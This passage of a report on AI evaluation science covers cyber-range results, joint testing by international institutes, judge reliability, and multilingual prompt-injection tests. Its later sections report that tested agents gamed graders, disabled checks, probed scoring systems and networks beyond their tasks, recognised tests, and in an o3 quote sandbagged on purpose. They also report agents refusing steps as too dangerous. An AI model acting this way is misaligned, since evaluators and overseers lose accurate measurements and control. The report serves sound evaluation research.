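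Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains soon require much larger budgets. Matching the gain from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would take another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens per attempt.

The token budget also affects the time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks at the current frontier rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Tasks that take people longer also tend to need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models gain more from a large budget, and the trend in horizons for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A tester who used only the small budget would underestimate both how capable agents are and how fast they are improving.

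Giving agents more tokens improves their scores only on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores kept rising on difficult mathematics and command-line tasks, but levelled off within the usual token budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own results, for example by running a program.

The feedback a test gives the model also matters. In one version of the experiment, software told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again, up to 999 times. In the other, it said only that the answer had been saved. The first version is fairly realistic for hacking, since an intruder finds out at once whether a password works, but it would be generous for medical advice, since a patient can't tell the model whether its answer is right.

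METR (2026) argues that a plain score is enough if extra spending on an agent's runs barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure needs to take spending into account. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If runs cost $1 each and 0.5% succeed, a success costs $200. If a larger budget raises the cost to $10 per run and the success rate to 20%, a success costs only $50. At $60 per run and 25%, it costs $240, because much of the extra money goes into runs that would fail anyway.

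The cheapest point on this curve is a sensible guide to what a criminal on a small budget could afford, but a well-funded government might pay $240 or far more.

With a 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. The total cost grows because testers need many tasks and several runs of each. Shorter runs can sometimes reduce this cost. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, 20 runs of up to a million tokens were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. But short runs are a poor guide to which new tasks a new model can solve.

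### Cyber ranges

Most of the cyber tasks in these experiments are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic to test advanced systems, and rarely simulate a defender's monitoring. The institute therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must combine many steps across several computers.

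AISI's cyber range The Last Ones imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack the equipment itself.

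A newer version of Mythos Preview solved both ranges within weeks, as AISI reported in May. In December the institute published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
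| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route through the network planted by its builders. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each computer for attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents started on a computer with network access but no login details for the company's systems. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research department. To do this, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges.

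GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

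GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. This estimate applies only to repeated attempts on the same network, and the agent might do much worse on another one.

A mistake in the router's settings also gave the agents an advantage that AISI had not intended. They could disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The error weakens any claim that the models can get into such a network from outside. It affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because that test also begins after the attacker has gained access. The next version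 of Zero Energy will test agents starting from both outside and inside the network.

The lack of active defenders seems a more serious limit. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, investigated alerts or shut the agents out. On a real network, an intruder who experiments for 15 hours would give defenders many chances to notice. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets but did not work well in the simulation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

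The latest models have saturated Zero Energy. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which require agents to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, are not yet saturated. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, but solved none in the Elite category. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for AI agents.

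## Do different institutes get the same result from the same test?

AISI built its own cyber ranges and ran the tests on them itself. A government relying on the results has to assume that another competent team would have got similar ones. The Network has tested this assumption in three joint exercises. In the first, institutes that compared their code and fixed the differences got scores within two points of one another. On a test where each institute wrote its own prompts, scores for the same model differed by as much as nine points.

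### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia. At the launch, the members signed a mission statement and went over the results of a first joint test, according to Jackson (2024) in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. The meeting also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

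The Network dropped the word "safety" from its name and took its present one in December 2025, when members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind evaluations. The United Kingdom is the Network's coordinator for 2026.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose public benchmarks they knew were largely saturated, because they wanted to study the process of joint testing rather than the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

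On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore scored it at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%. To find out why, the teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They had set different limits on the length of the model's working, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. A model with sound mathematics can still lose the mark if it runs out of space before reaching an answer or writes the answer in a form the software doesn't recognise.

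Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so about six in ten of the errors it first counted came from the test, not the model. The United States and Singapore used the same eight examples, and their final scores differed by 0.2 points. The United Kingdom's score was lower, at 94.8%, perhaps because it used different examples.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about short passages. Some can't be answered from the passage, to test whether the model will make something up. For this benchmark, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model included.

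| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | none | basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | four | basic | 77.5 |
| United States | none | detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Each of these scores is correct for its own set-up. The British figure is closer to what the model does with a plain request, and the American one to what it can do after someone has refined the prompt. But the margins of error mislead anyone who sees only one of the scores, because they cover chance variation within one set-up and leave out the much larger variation between set-ups. The institutes found it more informative to report a range of scores across prompting strategies.

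Only the United States ran the third benchmark, a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. The network has native speakers in ten places, so it is well placed to fix this problem, and the next two exercises concentrated on languages.

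### The same questions in ten languages

The Network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English to test whether the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), held in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking.

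Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and an LLM judge graded the answers. Each institute then had people check the grades in the languages they knew. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own set-ups. Most of the exercise therefore tested whether people agreed with the LLM judge's grades, rather than whether separate runs gave the same results.

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across languages. Other languages usually scored slightly below English, by no more than 10 to 15 points. Safeguards were strongest against requests to violate intellectual property and weakest against jailbreaks. English did worse than other languages on privacy.

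Some of the gaps between languages are too large to be chance. Korea compared attacks that tried to override a model's instructions in Korean and in English. The attack worked in only one language in 127 cases, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. If the language made no difference, a split that uneven would almost never occur. In Japan's run, the same kind of attack succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

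It is less clear what a score for a language measures, because models sometimes answer in a different one. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Another answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. An answer can also be safe by accident. In one French test, a model was told to avoid technical topics such as space travel, then asked to decode a hidden question about the Moon landing. The model misread it as a question about the world's largest country, and so passed.

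Reviewers also need to know which country's rules apply. One prompt tested respect for copyright by asking for a poem by T. S. Eliot. The Canadian reviewer who marked the Cantonese answers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there.

### When a judge agrees with people but misses half the problems

In six of the ten languages, the LLM judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers. Disagreement was highest for Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that gave harmful advice because it began with a warning. In one French case, the judge decided that a model had kept the password "Delta012" secret as instructed, even though the model had replied that it couldn't reveal the password, but that it was not "Delta012".

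Japan published full counts for 400 of its prompts, which make it possible to see what these errors do to a score.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, the judge also rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers, according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable answers, according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 bad answers, even though it agreed with people on whether an answer was acceptable in 90% of cases for the first model and 95% for the second. It also understated the gap between the models, at 7.5 points instead of about 13. It never rejected an answer that people accepted, so it could still be useful as a first filter if people also check the answers it passes.

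Even this comparison may overstate the judge's reliability, because the Japanese reviewers could see its verdicts while they worked and some may have followed them. Human grades also vary. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the same reviewer sometimes gave a different verdict on a second reading. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers. The rest, less than a fifth, may have come from the reviewers.

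The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, which the United Kingdom led. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that, because of the trouble with GSM8K, members agreed on prompts before they began. The United Kingdom then ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, and also ran it on Cybench in more than one language. All members read the logs in the same software, Inspect, so they didn't have to reconcile their methods afterwards.

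### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. The Network first reported it in July 2025, and the full report, Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise*, followed in January 2026. One strand, led by Singapore, tested whether two agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Testers used the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

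In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In another 38, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The other 25 were harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle. One asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

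The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller, open-weight agent passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. An agent could fail by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons.

An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. Canada's reviewers found that both agents resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. They concluded that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A clearer failure occurred in Telugu, when both agents posed as a Kenyan phone company and sent a customer to a fake page to change a payment PIN, which both refused to do in English.

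Translation also introduced errors, because an agent's tools are programs that have to match the names they are given. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool that searches for it, the search finds nothing. Some agents converted Telugu names back into English letters, and the tools then failed to match them. Members could check all the translations by hand, but they could not test every function.

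### Why the judges and reviewers disagreed

Two LLM judges graded the agents. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These rates were higher than those for chatbot answers, though Seah and colleagues warn that the models and tasks also differed.

Sometimes a judge misunderstood the task, as when it classed a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases it understood the task but applied a different standard from people. If an agent began a harmful job and then stopped to ask a question, people counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while a judge passed it because the job was unfinished. Some verdicts also contradicted themselves, such as one that acknowledged the agent had started on the task and then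 recorded an "outright refusal".

The judges were generally too lenient but sometimes too strict, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Japan published one judge's pass rates for each type of task next to those from human graders. Here are its English results for the stronger agent, converted into numbers of tasks:

| Type of task | Tasks | Passes, according to people | Passes, according to the judge |
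|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, planted instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request, easy to mishandle | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The totals are identical, although the judge and the reviewers must have disagreed on at least 30 tasks. Anyone who checked only the overall pass rate would have thought the judge was perfect. France similarly concluded from its own results that an overall pass rate means little when success requires refusing some tasks and completing others. It also noticed that the judge had to identify the type of each task, which the testers already knew, and wrote a new prompt without this step.

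The reviewers struggled with the same tasks, which raised questions such as whether an agent can safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Members discussed these cases but didn't settle all of them before marking, and some reviewers were quicker than others to call a run impossible to score.

This is probably why members quote different results for the same agents in English. Canada reports a pass rate of 57.1% for the larger agent, Korea 59.5% and France 60%. If Canada's figure is 89 passes out of 156, leaving out eight unscorable runs would raise it to 60.1%. On the 25 harmless tasks, Japan reports a pass rate of 28% (seven tasks) for the weaker agent and Australia 12% (three tasks). Australia says that in most of the failures, the agent stopped midway or couldn't complete a tool call. Reviewers were likely to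 disagree about how to treat such runs.

### How much can one run support?

All the fraud and leakage results come from a single run of each task. For a language in which an agent passed 46% of its 156 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54/156) ≈ 0.08

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 54%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 tasks.

That is precise enough to tell the two agents apart, since their averages differ by 23 points, but often too imprecise to compare languages. For example, the larger agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two results were independent samples, the interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 21 points.

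As with the two imaginary models on 200 questions, matching the results task by task helps. Korea did this for 239 English runs and their Korean counterparts. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 cases, and did the reverse in only 9. The difference is 17 points, with a standard error of

√(50 + 9 − (50 − 9)²/239) / 239 ≈ 0.03

The interval runs from about 11 to 23 points, so the agents almost certainly did score lower in Korean.

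Results for one type of task in one language can rest on very few runs. For example, only 13 fraud tasks had a planted instruction. The larger agent reportedly passed 1 of them in Mandarin (8%), 3 in Japanese (23%), 4 in English (31%) and all 13 in Kiswahili (100%). Chance could easily explain the differences between the first three results, but not the Kiswahili result. The pass rates alone don't show whether the agent behaved differently in Kiswahili or Kenya's reviewers marked it differently. To find out, another institute would have to mark the same transcripts without seeing Kenya's grades.

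### Which settings change an agent's score?

In the other strand of the third exercise, the United Kingdom, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on hacking puzzles. They used the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the InterCode benchmark. They first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Python programs and typing commands. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

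Few effects mattered in a statistical model that estimated them all together. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Model E solved about two-thirds of the tasks in InterCode and a tenth of those in Cybench. Asking the agents to reason in a more structured way had no significant effect. Removing one of the tools had no significant effect either, because the agents found ways around it, such as typing a command that ran Python. These workarounds used more tokens, though, and without the Python tool Model F used about 120 times as many on InterCode.

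Temperature mattered for one model and not for the other. Between the lowest and highest settings, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on InterCode, while its average score fell by 39%. Model F's results hardly changed. The likely reason is that Model F also had limits on how improbable a word it could choose, which Model E lacked. Two institutes that both report "temperature 1.15" may therefore have run quite different tests. (The closing summary of Seah and colleagues mixes up the two models on this point.)

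Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E often hit the limit, but mostly because it kept repeating a plan that had already failed, whereas Model F tended to give up early. This finding was soon out of date, since AISI's later experiments showed that models released from November 2025 make good use of much larger token budgets. The more lasting advice is to try several limits on a comparable model before choosing one.

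The repeated attempts also suggest that the single runs in the fraud and leakage strand may be unreliable. On 49% of the InterCode tasks, Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. For Model F, the share was 57%. A single attempt would therefore have given an unreliable result on about half of the tasks. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be a reasonable number for tasks like these.

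Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. One task required a file from the internet that a person could open in a browser but the agents' isolated computer couldn't reach, so each agent failed all ten of its attempts. The instructions for another task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A search for phrases such as "Service unavailable" found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. These figures are rough, because "Timeout" can also mean that the agent wrote a slow program.

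Shared software doesn't protect against faults like these, because institutes that run the same broken task will all get the same score, which will be too low. The common tools that removed the differences seen in the first exercise make results easier to reproduce, but they also spread any mistake to everyone who uses them. Institutes therefore need to read transcripts even when their scores match, and it would help if one of them occasionally built its own version of a test.

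### What the members agreed

In February 2026 members published eight points of agreement. Several of them answer problems from the joint exercises:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should match the effort they put into elicitation to the purpose of the test.
- They should check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
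- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
- They should include estimates of uncertainty and make test conditions resemble real use.
- They should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

These principles are sensible, but two institutes could follow all eight and still score the same model nine points apart, because the list sets no minimum number of runs, no standard prompt and no limit on how far a judge's scores may differ from people's. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presented the list in the United States as a set of practices for automated evaluations, although some of the points apply to any test.

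Members left five questions open. They had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which is an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. UK AISI notes that some useful tests, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk. Members were also undecided about what to prioritise with limited money and staff, how much to publish when details could help someone cause harm, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models. Singapore, Canada and France have since published papers on three of the five questions.

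The first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dated July 2026, turns some of the principles into procedures. It covers only automated tests of models because, the Network explains, new evaluators will probably start with those.

That leaves out three of the four methods that UK AISI named in 2024 (red-teaming, human uplift studies and agent evaluations), as well as tests of a model's tendencies and assessments by subject experts. For agents and uplift studies, the guidance refers readers to work by NIST, METR, RAND and academic researchers. It notes that many of its steps also apply to agents, but the largest joint exercise showed that agent tests need much more standardising, from how tools are worded to how partly completed crimes are scored. After a members' meeting in Seoul that month, AISI reported that the members would next work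 on further shared practices, particularly for agents.

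## What if the tested model cheats, recognises the test or holds back?

The joint exercises found faults that the testers had introduced, such as a misnamed file. A capable model can also make its own results misleading. Cheating makes its score too high, and holding back makes it too low. If it recognises the test, it may behave better than it would with real users. In 2026, agents trying to pass tests also broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

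### Scoring without solving the task

An agent cheats when it gets credit for a task without solving it as the testers intended. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define this as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. Their definition does not depend on intent, since an agent that misreads the rules spoils the measurement as much as one that knowingly breaks them.

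Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, describe two forms of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have been able to look. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. For example, an agent that has to repair an old software bug can commit the first by reading a newer version of the software that already has the fix, or the second by switching off the check that the bug causes to fail. Agents have many such opportunities because, as NIST points out, they can often run programs and use the internet.

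CAISI searched its old transcripts with a tool based on a language model, and people then checked each successful cheat the tool flagged.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | disabled checks or wrote code that fitted only the tests | 0.2% |
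| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | crashed a server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, and they are shares of all runs, not just successful ones. This makes the CVE-Bench figure more serious than it looks. If agents had solved 20% of the tasks, cheating in 4.8% of runs would account for about a quarter of their successes.

The averages also don't show differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five cases where a model passed by disabling checks or fitting its code to the tests. All five came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which did this on 1% of 498 tasks, while the other four models had no such cases. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks were at fault.

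Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Every model in CAISI's Cybench analysis tried to guess the answer to at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Agents also edited test files on SWE-bench, but the scoring system restored the files before grading, so the edits had no effect.

AISI used a language model to review each run of its own cyber tests for attempts to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model examined tried to cheat some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the task, and probed the scoring software for the answer. One agent, whose task was impossible because of a set-up mistake, tried so persistently to reach AISI's evaluation systems that it set off a security alert.

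More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat, and it thinks the differences in their cheating rates depend largely on how companies train them. The kinds of cheating also varied widely between models, and models sometimes tried more than one method in a single run. Testers can't use cheating rates from one set of tests to correct scores on another, because the opportunities to cheat differ.

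### Correcting a score

To correct a score, testers need to audit that test's own transcripts. Suppose an agent solves 600 of 1,000 tasks, a score of 60%. Reviewers read a random 50 of the 600 successful transcripts and find that 5 were cheats. If the rest contain the same share, the corrected score is

0.60 × (1 − 5/50) = 0.54

or 54%. But 50 transcripts are a small sample. The true share of cheats could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, which puts the corrected score between about 47% and 57%. The original score had a margin of error of only 3 points, so most of the uncertainty now comes from the audit. If the reviewers had read 200 transcripts and found 20 cheats, the range would be about 51% to 56%.

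Even if an audit of 50 transcripts found no cheating, the true share of transcripts with cheating could still be as high as about 6%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to failed attacks.

The correction treats every cheat as a failure. Some agents might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut, in which case 54% understates their ability. The figure is too high if the reviewers miss cheats. If they catch only four in five, for example, the real share of cheats is 12.5% and the score falls to 52.5%.

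A better solution is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Hamin and Edelman also suggest stating the rules clearly in the prompt and agreeing on what agents may do in each benchmark. Otherwise one laboratory may allow internet searches that another counts as cheating, and their scores won't be comparable.

### Searching the transcripts

Transcripts can run to a million tokens each, so reviewers need help from software. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that included researchers from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, explains how to divide the work. Its main example is a run of Cybench in which models scored unexpectedly badly.

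The researchers first read some of the transcripts themselves. They recommend starting with successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, which may reveal a shortcut, and with models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. In the low-scoring Cybench runs, they noticed agents that had declined important steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. They then searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed many refusals because models word their refusals in many ways.

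Next they had a language model scan the transcripts and sort them into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without openly refusing, and persistent refusal. At first, the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers had to clarify its task. Scanners may also report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise making a scanner cite the relevant lines and explain its assessment before giving a verdict.

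The last step is to check the scanner against human labels, ideally from people who haven't seen its verdicts. This is difficult when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a cheat, and a scanner catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 288 runs, of which only 31% are cheats, so people have to check every one. The 10 cheats it missed are among the 9,712 runs it didn't flag. A reviewer who read 300 of those would probably find none and might conclude the scanner had missed nothing. AISI instead checked its scanner on cheats that people had already identified, which gives a better estimate of how many it misses, at least for familiar kinds of cheating.

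Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors in 25. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had faults in the database or the grading. Averaged over 13 models, agents passed 20.8% of all the tasks five times out of five, and 40.0% of the 25 sound ones. This implies that they passed less than 2% of the faulty tasks all five times. However, the researchers started with tasks that almost every agent had failed, so they were less likely to notice tasks that were too easy, such as those an empty reply could pass.

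Some critics would prefer testers to build better benchmarks, so that nobody has to read transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks. Another objection is that a success should count even if the agent reached it by an unexpected route. This is partly right in cybersecurity, where a real attacker can crash a server or look up a known solution. But a test should predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and an answer copied from a blog post about the test won't help it break into a network that nobody has written about.

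The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Language models do most of the transcript reading, people have to check their work, and the money could have paid for more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is easier than carrying out a long task. That is probably right when a model copies an answer, but less so when an agent disguises what it is doing.

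### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

AISI has tried the easier method of asking models whether they had cheated. The models did not consistently admit to it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

The models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, was not a reliable guide either. Models often cheated without mentioning it there, and in other cases they considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. In December 2026, UK AISI reported more generally that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable check on what models do.

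### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. It matters most in tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it will deceive a user, because good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards, just as a driver may keep to the speed limit only during a driving test. Tests of skill are less affected, because a model that shows a skill in a test also has it outside the test.

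Testers often leave clues that a model is being tested. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, showed agents a file path containing the word "benchmark", a flaw discovered only later. In April 2026 AISI reported placing an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Some agents in the Network's joint exercise also showed signs of recognising the simulation.

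Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were tests. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both recognised tests more easily in agent transcripts than in chats.

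A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, so researchers also count how often it mentions being tested without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations, misbehaviour became moderately more common in some tests, which suggests that the model's good results depended partly on recognising the test.

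The 13% counts only remarks, so the model may have recognised other tests without mentioning it. A model's written reasoning leaves out much of what influences its behaviour. Training that discourages remarks about tests could also remove the remarks without stopping the model from recognising tests.

A worked example shows how misleading this silence can be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80 tests out of 100. The testers will measure a rate of

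0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Now suppose the model mentions the test in half of the 80 cases, and the testers discard those 40 runs. The model still recognised the test in 40 of the remaining 60. The measured rate rises to 4%, still well below the true 10%, so discarding these runs removes only part of the error. Searching for words like "test" can also discard the wrong runs, because a programming agent has to test its code.

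Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. According to the website Nexairi Mentis, a UK AISI case study from April 2026 found that models could not reliably distinguish its tests from real deployment. This does not establish that the scenarios were a valid test of how models behave in deployment, as the website concludes, because a model might be unable to classify a scenario when asked and still respond to a clue in it. A more direct check is to run the same scenario with and without obvious clues that it is a test. If the model's behaviour changes, its results depend on how it interprets the situation. If the behaviour does not change, the model may have ignored the clues, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

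### Is a low score real?

A model may benefit from scoring low on a test for dangerous abilities. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, has already appeared in written reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 considered that it might be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another transcript, o3 considered underperforming but eventually answered honestly. Its score would have been the same if it had never considered underperforming.

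Most low scores have more ordinary explanations than a model holding back. The model may lack the ability, refuse the task or be missing a tool. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool-use errors accounted for at least half of failed tasks in some studies, and that a scoring bug in one set of agent tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers should rule out these explanations before they suspect the model of holding back.

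Crude sandbagging is easy to detect. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that scores 10% has almost certainly recognised right answers and avoided them, because blind guessing would score that low less than once in a thousand tries. Failing easy questions while getting hard ones right is also suspicious. But a careful sandbagger could match a weaker model's results by answering the easy questions and failing the hard ones.

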